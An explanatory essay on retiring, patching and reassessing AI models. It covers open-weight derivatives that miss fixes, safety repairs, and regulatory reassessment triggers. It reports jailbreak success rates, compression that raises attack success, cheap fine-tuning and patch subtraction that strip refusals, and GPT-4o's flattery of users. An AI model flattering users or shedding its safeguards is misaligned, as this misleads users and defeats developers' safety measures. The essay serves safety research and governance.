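Providers can deliberately retire models slowly. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, though it reserves the right to give less for safety or legal reasons. Until a snapshot is retired, the provider can put a new classifier in front of it, which corrects the served system without changing the weights. This may be the best compromise for a serious fault, but customers who expected the system to stay the same will find that some answers have changed.

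Retiring a model also creates work for customers, sometimes repeatedly. When OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API in February 2026, it recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement. It shut down that model in July, about five months later. Anyone who followed the advice had to test and adjust their product twice. Dated snapshots last longer. The first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months.

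Customers who have fine-tuned a model lose more, because OpenAI stops running their version when it retires the base model. They can't always fine-tune a replacement, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers won't be able to start fine-tuning on OpenAI's self-serve platform.

When a model is retired, researchers can no longer repeat their experiments on it. Requests for a retired model typically return only an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. OpenAI shut down the first GPT-4o snapshot on October 23, 2026, so a scientist who doubts a published result about that version cannot rerun the test unless OpenAI grants special access. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few university groups could afford to run a large model that way.

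The most emotional dispute was over GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and some of them described losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By OpenAI's count, about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day at that point, which is several hundred thousand people in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

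Those users were attached to how GPT-4o answered, so the weights standard describes their loss poorly. OpenAI kept some dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API after February, but these were different versions from the one in ChatGPT and lacked its system prompt and its memory of past conversations. Users looking for the same companion there may have found little in common besides the name.

The warmth people missed in GPT-4o was hard to separate from its habit of agreeing with them, a fault that gave OpenAI a good reason to retire the model. But OpenAI handled the first withdrawal badly, because it gave people who relied on GPT-4o no time to prepare. Keeping both models available for months was more humane, though it also kept a known problem in use for longer.

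Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, without committing to act on them. Keeping the weights is cheap compared with keeping a model in service, and it makes retirement reversible. But while a model is retired, outside researchers can't test it and users can't talk to it. To bring the model back as people knew it, Anthropic would also need the old system prompt, the settings and the code that picked each token, which the promise doesn't cover.

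## Open-weight copies that never receive the fix

Nobody can retire an open-weight model the way a developer can retire a hosted one. People who have the files can publish altered versions, which others download and alter in turn. If the original states the wrong dose for a fever medicine, every copy starts out with the same fault. A copy gets the developer's correction only if somebody notices the correction and applies it.

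### Where the correction stops

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model in January that gives a wrong drug dose. A clinic downloads it to its own server. A volunteer fine-tunes it to answer medical questions in Turkish. Someone else averages the Turkish model's weights with those of another model, and a third person compresses the merged model to run on a laptop. A company builds an app for parents on the compressed copy. The error was in the original weights, so all of these copies have it unless later training happened to change it.

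In June the developer finds the error and publishes corrected weights.

| Copy | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Private download | The clinic | Hear about the correction, download the new files and retest |
| Turkish fine-tune | The volunteer | Fine-tune the corrected model again, if the training data still exists |
| Merged model | The person who merged it | Wait for a new Turkish model, then merge again |
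| Compressed copy | The person who compressed it | Wait for a new merged model, then compress it |
| App | The company | Wait for a new compressed copy, then test and release the app |

The developer may not even know that the clinic has a copy. If the volunteer has lost interest, the correction stops at the second row, and the people in the last three rows may never receive it.

As a partial exception, software that fetches the model by name each time it starts may load the new version automatically if the developer replaces the files under the old name. This helps only people who use the original model, and such a silent change can break a product.

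Real families of models have similar bottlenecks. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of models on Hugging Face, which then held 1.86 million. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had derivatives of their own, so the other 128 descended from those two. If IBM corrected a fault, most of the family would depend on two maintainers to pass on the fix, unless people further down started again from IBM's corrected model.

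*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the same pattern for a security flaw in some weight files, whose format can run hidden code on the computer that opens them. The paper traces one such model to 24 fine-tuned descendants and 82 Spaces, which are small apps hosted on Hugging Face. The model also turned up in a plug-in for another software project, which distributed it further. Security warnings stay attached to the original model. A flaw like this is easier to repair than a wrong dose, because the wrong dose is in the weights themselves, while a maintainer can fix the flaw by saving the same weights in a safer format.

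Many people also get their copy from someone other than the developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that republishes compressed models, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. In an emergency, an intermediary that large could deliver a corrected copy to more people than most developers can.

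### How many derivatives there are, and who looks after them

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted the derivatives that Hugging Face listed for several small models on January 7, 2026.

| Base model | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Merges | Compressed copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 845 | 617 | 25 | 230 | 1,717 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 608 | 173 | 14 | 235 | 1,030 |
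| Gemma 3 1B | 362 | 47 | 10 | 20 | 439 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 234 | 10 | 2 | 26 | 272 |

The count for the larger Llama-3.1-8B was 3,353 fine-tunes and adapters. All these figures exclude private copies and public ones whose makers didn't name the parent model.

Copying a project's changes from one site to another is easier than passing on a safety fix, and it is the kind of upkeep that has been measured best. Many projects keep their training code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and publish the finished weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the timing of changes on the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.8 days to appear on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4% of families, activity on the two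 sites hardly overlapped, and work often continued on one after it had stopped on the other. One Indonesian project changed its code through July and August 2020, but its Hugging Face page was not updated until late September and then received only a few of the changes.

The study measured when people were active on each site, so it can't show whether a particular correction arrived. It also compared two sites for the same project, which the same people can often update. Strangers who made a derivative probably take longer, and many probably never update it, but that is an inference. No published study seems to measure how many derivatives adopt a safety fix, or how soon. A researcher could measure this by listing a model's derivatives on the day of a correction, then testing each for the old fault three months later.

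A maintainer may also have trouble noticing a fix, since model names and documentation on Hugging Face often don't show that the weights have changed.

Users can't rely on documentation to learn which copies are safe. Only 67% of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had a model card, the page that describes a model's purpose and limits. The median card had 238 words, and cards tended to get shorter and more formulaic from parent to derivative.

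Han and Takahashi looked for safety information in the model cards. Of 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of the four small models, 147 (5.5%) had cards that documented a safety aim or measure. For Llama-3.1-8B, 324 of 3,353 (9.7%) did. They may have missed some, because a language model judged only the cards that passed a keyword filter. Their counts can also include notes that the maker had removed the model's refusals. When they tested a sample of models, the safety notes were a poor guide to how the models behaved.

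*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" that applies to a single release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to replace the card with one based on new tests. This would make it harder for maintainers to present the parent model's test results as their own. It wouldn't help with the thousands of derivatives whose makers no longer maintain them, and it can't settle the legal question of what duties people who modify models have.

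### Adding the correction to a derivative

The volunteer with the Turkish model might hope to avoid training it again. In ordinary software, an engineer can often copy the few lines that changed in a new release into a modified version. The equivalent for weights is a subtraction and an addition:

new derivative = old derivative + (corrected base − old base)

The patch is the difference between the corrected base and the old base, with one number for each weight. If a weight is 2.0 in the old base and 2.3 in the corrected base, its patch is 0.3. If the same weight is 1.9 in the Turkish model, the updated Turkish model gets 1.9 + 0.3 = 2.2. Applying the patch takes minutes and needs no training data, but all three models must have the same arrangement of weights.

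Applying the developer's weight change to a derivative can still fail, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Suppose a model calculates a dose in millilitres by multiplying two weights, 2 and 3, and gets 6 when the right answer is 5. The developer corrects this by lowering the second weight by 0.5, to 2.5. In a lightly fine-tuned derivative with weights of 2.1 and 3, the same change gives 2.1 × 2.5 = 5.25, which is nearly right. But a heavily retrained derivative might reach the old wrong answer with weights of 6 and 1, and there the same change gives 6 × 0.5 = 3, a different wrong dose.

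Derivatives published as a separate adapter are the simplest case, because the owner can attach the adapter to the corrected base and get the same result as the formula. The maintainer of a merged model needs to know how the models were combined. If the merged model is an average of two models and only one of them descends from the faulty base, the maintainer should add only half of the difference.

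Compressed copies are even harder to patch, because rounding may erase the patch's small changes to the weights. If a copy stores its weights in steps of 0.1, adding 0.03 to a weight of 1.9 and rounding gives 1.9 again. The maintainer has to patch the uncompressed model and then compress it.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the same sum in a different order, calculating what fine-tuning had changed in one version of a model and adding those changes to another. In the test closest to the volunteer's problem, they fine-tuned Llama 3.0 in Turkish and added the changes to Llama 3.1. The newer model's score on a Turkish general-knowledge exam rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the old Turkish model's. A Sinhala version gained nothing, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the old Sinhala model.

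Lin and colleagues then varied the distance between the two versions, using checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. The last checkpoint solved 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and 75.5% after they fine-tuned it directly. Adding the changes from fine-tuning a slightly earlier checkpoint instead raised its score to 77.1%, but adding those from a much earlier checkpoint lowered it to 19.6%. They conclude that the method works best when the two versions are "linearly connected", which roughly means that a blend of their weights in any proportion also works well.

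A narrow correction should leave the new base very close to the old one, so the volunteer's model would probably still work in Turkish. It's less clear that it would stop giving the wrong dose. Lin and colleagues measured broad abilities such as mathematics and following instructions, and a correction to a single behaviour could be more fragile. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that ordinary fine-tuning can erase edits, and the volunteer's training may have altered the weights that the correction depends on.

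No one can yet reliably predict when a transfer will work, which *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) calls an open question. In its preliminary experiments, transfers were more reliable when the borrowed changes pointed in a similar direction to those that training the receiving model would have produced. This is hard to use as a warning sign because a maintainer would have to do the training to compare the directions. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes another way to move fine-tuning to a new release without retraining, and also stresses the need to check the result.

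A failed transfer can still be useful. The OLMo model that had dropped to 19.6% reached 78.6% after further fine-tuning, slightly better than a model fine-tuned from scratch. But the volunteer would then need the training data and computing time that the transfer was supposed to save.

### Faults that compression adds

A compressed copy may need a patch even when the original doesn't. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits per weight with the popular AWQ method. With settings that make the model's answers more random, compression raised the attack success rate from 29.8% to 42.4%. The model's score on a standard conversation test fell only from 6.65 to 6.51, so a maintainer who checked only answer quality would have seen little wrong.

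Some compression methods also adjust the model using a few example conversations. Before compression, attacks on the model Chen and colleagues tested succeeded 0.3% of the time. After they compressed it with one of these methods, AQLM, attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time when they used ten ordinary examples and 77.4% when they used ten harmful ones. Someone who downloads a compressed model usually cannot tell which examples its maker used.

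Chen and colleagues repair compressed models by using the uncompressed version's answers as examples of safe behaviour and changing only the weights that matter most for safety. They tested older models of about 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. A developer's patch for the original model wouldn't be designed to repair damage from compression, and anyone who compresses the patched model could cause that damage again.

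### Repairs designed for derivatives

Researchers have started to design safety patches for whole families of derivatives. *TRACE* (2026) describes a patch that a provider trains once and adds to many fine-tunes of the same base model, without seeing the fine-tuning data. NeST and Safety Direction Adapter have the same goal, but NeST trains a new patch for each derivative, while Safety Direction Adapter requires no training.

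In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) first search the original model for "safety neurons", the units whose activity best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They group units that respond in similar ways and train one shared adjustment for each group, keeping every other weight frozen. For a derivative, they reuse the groups but retrain the adjustments on examples of refusals and helpful answers. The method trains about 0.4 million parameters on average, far fewer than full fine-tuning.

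The repair was tested on ten public derivatives of ten different models. Before the repair, jailbreaks succeeded on average 44.5% of the time against the original models and 53.8% against the derivatives. Afterward, the derivatives' average was 0.8%, and none was above 1.6%. The rate for a medical chatbot based on Llama 3.2 fell from 64.7% to 0.4%.

A single classifier graded those answers. On the original models, the average rate after NeST was 3.9% according to a second classifier and 1.1% according to the first, so the rate for derivatives may be somewhat higher too. The side effects are also uncertain. On the original models, NeST lowered the average MMLU score from 60.9% to 57.2%, and the models refused only 0.9% of harmless questions. But those questions came from the same collection of reasoning problems as the harmless training examples, so they wouldn't show whether the medical chatbot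 had started to refuse a parent who asks what to do about an overdose.

Han and Takahashi avoid training altogether. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the developer's own safety-trained model, record its internal state after each one, and subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. After scaling to length 1, this gives a direction, v, that helps separate the two kinds of prompt. The patch for a grid of weights W is

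ΔW = λ v (vᵀ W)

This strengthens the part of the layer's output that points along v. If λ is 0.2 and that part is 10, it becomes 12, and anything at right angles to v stays the same. For a small model, finding the directions takes a minute or two on one processor. The same file fits every fine-tune with the same base and architecture.

The gains were much smaller than NeST's. Across eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B, most of them public fine-tunes, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100. Meta's own safety-trained version scored 55.8. The score for answering harmless requests fell from 30.0 to 27.9, and three of the eight models did worse overall with the patch. On four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6. All these figures are rough because the three AI judges that graded the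 answers agreed unanimously on only 22% of them. Using only one judge's grades could turn some of the safety gains into losses.

Both studies included Vikhr, a Russian-language model based on Llama-3.2-1B. NeST cut successful jailbreaks against it from 32.1% to 0.9%. Han and Takahashi's patch raised Vikhr's safety score by only 0.5 points and lowered its overall score by 1.8, although choosing different harmless prompts to find v turned the overall loss into a gain of 0.5. The tests aren't directly comparable, but it makes sense that a repair trained for one derivative would fit it better than one made for a whole family.

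For a maintainer, the choice is mostly about effort. NeST requires safety examples and a training run for each derivative. Han and Takahashi's patch requires only loading a file, though they recommend testing before and after for any serious use. If a derivative's maintainer has disappeared, the people running it must apply either repair themselves.

Users who want a less safe model can also undo the repair, and many already remove the original safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Subtracting Han and Takahashi's patch instead of adding it can also weaken refusals. They plan to release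 their adapters in stages, after checking for possible misuse. Behrouzi and colleagues designed NeST for hosted models and exclude attackers who have the weights.

### Withdrawing a release after people have copied it

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the WizardLM-2 open-weight models and took them down about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before a release, and that it would publish the models again after testing them. By the time the files came down, people had downloaded the weights and some had reposted them, so anyone who wanted a copy could still find one.

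Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o but cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that stopping downloads of a harmful model can still slow its spread, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. This is plausible for most users, who tend to move to newer models anyway, but it won't work on someone who wants the old model because of its fault.

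Taking files down can also alert users who would miss a correction. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps downloading old models automatically, often without anyone making meaningful use of them. If the files disappear, that software may stop working, and its owner will have to find out why. This would be a harsh way to notify a clinic, but it may be justified for a serious fault if the developer provides a tested replacement at the same time.

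### Licences that ask for the latest version

Some developers have tried to use licences to oblige users to update. OpenRAIL is a family of licences that let anyone use a model but forbid certain harmful uses. The OpenRAIL licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 also required users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version of the model. Google's original terms for its Gemma models, from February 2024, contained a similar clause.

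There is no well-known case of a developer enforcing one of these clauses, and enforcement would be difficult. The developer can't see which version is running on a private server. A volunteer could argue that retraining a derivative goes beyond reasonable effort, and it isn't obvious what "the latest version" means for a model that somebody else has changed.

Users may not know about the clause. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to carry more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. For instance, derivatives of models under Meta's Llama 3 licence often carry Apache 2.0, which has few restrictions. Someone who downloads a derivative and reads only its licence could miss an obligation to update.

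Strict enforcement would also create problems. A clinic that had tested one version on its own dosing questions would have to switch to another that might get some of them wrong. A narrower clause would make more sense. It could require users to install a correction, or stop using the model, only when the developer announces a specific and serious fault.

### Repairing a model without the developer

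Open weights also have an advantage over hosted models here, because the clinic doesn't have to wait for the developer to fix the model. It can add the official dosing table to the system prompt, train an adapter on correct answers, or edit the weights, and then test the result on its own questions.

Open weights also let more people look for faults. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Özcan and colleagues want stricter standards for open releases, but they agree that open weights let outsiders study and test models directly.

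A vendor also cannot take back a version that people have downloaded. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the users who protested its removal could have kept using it, including its tendency to flatter them, and researchers could still repeat experiments on its retired snapshots.

These benefits are substantial for people who know which model they are running and can maintain it. They are much less useful to a parent using an app built on a compressed copy of a merged model, who may not know which model gave the answer. The company behind the app could fix the model, but only after it learns of the fault.

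When developers release corrected weights, they could also publish the questions that reveal the fault. A maintainer could then check in a few minutes whether a derivative is affected, and whether adding the difference between the old and corrected weights has fixed it. This would work well for a fault such as a wrong drug dose. But attackers could use the questions that reveal a jailbreak to exploit every unrepaired copy, so the developer would have to share those privately with the maintainers it could find.

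## When a changed model must be assessed again

A safety assessment covers the version that the developer tested, but people often use one that has changed since. Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be expensive and delay fixes, but if it were never repeated, people would be relying on results for a model that may no longer exist. Regulators and labs have therefore written rules, called triggers, for which changes call for a new assessment.

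Most of these triggers concern disasters, so they have little to do with a chatbot that starts giving the wrong dose of a fever medicine. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), for example, covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evade control. Wrong doses given to thousands of families, one at a time, would probably fall outside that definition.

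### One model for life in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Providers must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, so it matters whether a changed version counts as the same model or a new one.

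The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model through every change its provider makes after the start of the large pre-training run, whether before or after release. GPT-4o therefore remained the same model after the update that made it flatter users. This standard depends only on common origin, not on whether the weights, the served system or the answers stay the same.

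A provider can't avoid new tests by calling an updated model the same model. It must keep its documentation current and continue assessing the risks, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't specify how big a change has to be to require a new assessment. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

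Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has become "materially undermined". The code's examples include further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, access to new tools, more computing power when answering, a serious incident or near miss, and the discovery that earlier tests were misleading.

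If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It may reuse parts of the old assessment that still apply. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as after a set time or a set amount of training. For each of its most capable models, it also has to send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe or safer than a model already assessed.

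The word "materially" leaves a lot to the company's judgement. But a strength of the code is that the trigger for reassessment depends on the safety argument rather than the size of the change. If a company argues that its model is safe because a classifier blocks questions about weapons, loosening the classifier may undermine that argument even though the model's weights are the same.

The rules are different when someone other than the original provider changes the model. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

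Modifiers who don't know how many operations were used to train the original model, and can't estimate the number, use a fixed threshold instead. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. This can be much stricter than the ordinary threshold. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the ordinary threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, but a modifier who doesn't know the training figure has to apply about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a tenth as much.

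A modifier who crosses the threshold normally must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on full risk assessment duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in "exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications are currently large enough. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review a compute threshold in 2026.

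These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments made in July 2026, postponed separate rules for AI in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, until December 2027. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in service by then will come under those rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An operator could therefore avoid the rules by leaving an old system unchanged, even if it has faults.

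### California and New York let developers define the trigger

The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

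The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports, but they don't need a framework, so they aren't required to state their definition anywhere.

SB 53 can also require a developer to publish a report on a changed model, but that doesn't necessarily mean testing the model again. The report must summarise the assessments that the developer's own framework requires. If the framework requires no new assessment after a certain kind of update, the developer may have nothing new to summarise.

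The definitions that developers write for themselves still bind them to some extent. A large developer must comply with its framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. A company that stopped counting post-training updates as substantial would therefore break the law unless it published and justified that change.

An update can also bring a model under California's law for the first time, because the law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁶. If it uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ on post-training over the next year, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model.

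New York will have nearly the same trigger from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's wording on substantial modification and also lets the developer define the term. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

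The New York law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it after any "material change" to its contents. A new version of the model wouldn't require a renewal, because the statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, and it might use that power to define "substantially modified" for everyone. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law. A proposed second act would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These auditors could check whether a company applies its own definition of "substantially modified" consistently. Illinois has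 also passed a frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### The triggers in the labs' own policies

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework built around capability thresholds. When a model becomes capable enough to give serious help with a biological weapon, for example, the lab has to add stronger security and safeguards. The lab must decide when to test an updated model again to learn whether it has crossed a threshold.

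Labs often rewrite these policies, and some older versions are more useful as examples because they set numerical thresholds for reassessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. That meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in method, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no good way to measure its effect on capability. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

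OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgement. It covered incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability, as well as significant changes in how OpenAI deployed a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, that made the existing safety reports no longer reasonably applicable.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) uses another kind of trigger, a change in who uses the model. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from staff to the public. Reviewing a model before staff use it makes sense because it can cause harm inside a company before customers see it. But a model that is already public has passed the last review, so if OpenAI retrains it, the reviews help only if the company treats the retrained version as a new model that has to go through the stages again.

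Capability thresholds have a different weakness, which is that they can miss changes that make a model more harmful without making it more capable. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users did not obviously make it better at anything dangerous. Similarly, removing a model's refusals gives users access to dangerous information the model already contained, but doesn't add any.

### Four changes under each rule

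The table applies these rules to four common changes. "Capability thresholds" means numerical triggers like those in the older Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies.

| Change | EU code of practice | California and New York | Capability thresholds | OpenAI's stage reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Only if it materially affects the safety argument | Probably not | No | Probably not |
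| Retrained classifier | If it weakens the safety argument | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| New post-training on the same base | If the change is material | If the developer's definition includes it | Once the gains are large enough | If the result counts as a new model |
| Outsider's cheap fine-tune that removes refusals | No duty on the outsider | No duty on the outsider | No | No |

Most of the rules don't cover a new system prompt, because they apply to models and the prompt is outside the model. Yet old instructions that came back into use led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025. The code of practice comes closest to covering such a change. It applies to models, not whole systems, but companies that sign it agree to consider the software around the model as far as they can foresee its effects. Even so, a company could reasonably, and usually correctly, conclude that a prompt about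 tone would not affect systemic risk.

The case for releasing Fable 5 depended heavily on its biology classifier, which Anthropic replaced in August 2026 with one that blocks far fewer requests. A rule based on a capability threshold would not have required a new assessment, since the model's weights were the same. Under the code of practice, Anthropic would have to reassess if the new classifier let through enough harmful requests to undermine its safety argument. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without a published figure for the share of harmful requests it blocks.

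By contrast, Anthropic strengthened its safety argument in July when it retrained a classifier to block a reported jailbreak. The code wouldn't normally require a company to do a full assessment before releasing a fix like that. The jailbreak might count as a near miss and require an updated report, but Anthropic could write it after releasing the fix, "within a reasonable amount of time".

All the approaches can cover new post-training, though most let the developer decide whether a particular update counts. Even the strictest reading of the code wouldn't guarantee good results. A full reassessment of GPT-4o in April 2025 would have missed the flattery unless OpenAI had thought to test for it.

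None of the rules in the table apply to someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required computing power to train a frontier model. A person who briefly fine-tunes somebody else's model doesn't meet that definition, and the labs' policies cover only the labs themselves.

The EU's compute test does not catch cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. Toh and Jain cite research that did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Meta trained Llama 2's 70 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The test's threshold is a third of that, or 2.8 × 10²³. At $2 an hour, $200 rents a processor for 100 hours, enough for perhaps 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The fine-tune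 would have to use more than 5,000 times as much compute before the person who made it became a provider.

The Commission uses compute only as an indicator of whether systemic risk has changed significantly. In principle, it could decide that removing refusals from a very capable model is a significant change in risk. But in its FAQ, the Commission tells developers that they become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, which suggests that removing refusals alone would not count.

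It is less clear who has modified a model when an outsider fine-tunes it through the developer's API. The Commission would decide case by case, and one important factor may be who controls the weights. That seems sensible, because the developer of a hosted model can inspect the training examples, test the result and shut the model down.

### How fifteen small updates add up

A rule can work for each update and still fail over a year. Suppose a lab releases 15 updates, each of which makes a model 10% better at some dangerous task. The increases multiply:

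1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.18

The final version is more than four times as capable as the first on that measure. If the lab's rule requires a new assessment after a 50% increase, whether the final version needs one depends on which earlier version the lab compares it with.

| Update | Capability (start = 1) | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the last assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
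| 4 | 1.46 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 10% | 61%: reassess |
| 10 | 2.59 | 10% | 61%: reassess |
| 15 | 4.18 | 10% | 61%: reassess |

The lab reassesses the model three times if it compares each version with the last one it assessed, but never if it compares each version with the one immediately before it.

The second comparison also makes a change easier to detect. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed against the first version, and this rate also rises by a tenth with each update. On a test of 1,000 adversarial prompts, successes rise from 20 to 22 after one update. Chance alone could easily cause a difference of four or five, so a careful engineer would dismiss the increase. After 15 updates, the number is about 84, an increase too large to be explained by chance.

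In practice, some updates offset others. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the model almost where it started, so counting updates would trigger many unnecessary assessments. Changes could still plausibly add up in one direction, because labs work hard to make models more capable and customers press them to loosen safeguards.

Anthropic's 2024 policy handled this well by comparing each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, so the 15th update in the example would have crossed the fourfold threshold. The six-month limit would often have applied first. The EU code is similar. A company must check whether the argument in its most recent Model Report still holds, and the six-month rule limits how old that report can get for its most capable models. California and New York let the developer choose the baseline, so a company could comply while comparing every update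 with the one before, provided its framework described that method.

Drift is harder to catch when several people modify a model. Suppose one company modifies an open-weight model using 20% of the original training compute, and a second company adds another 20% to the result. Their combined 40% exceeds the Commission's threshold of a third, but neither company becomes a provider because each modification is below the threshold. The second company may not know what the first one did.

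### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the agency again before making a significant change to an approved device. For software that improves with new data, this could mean applying every time the manufacturer retrains it. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

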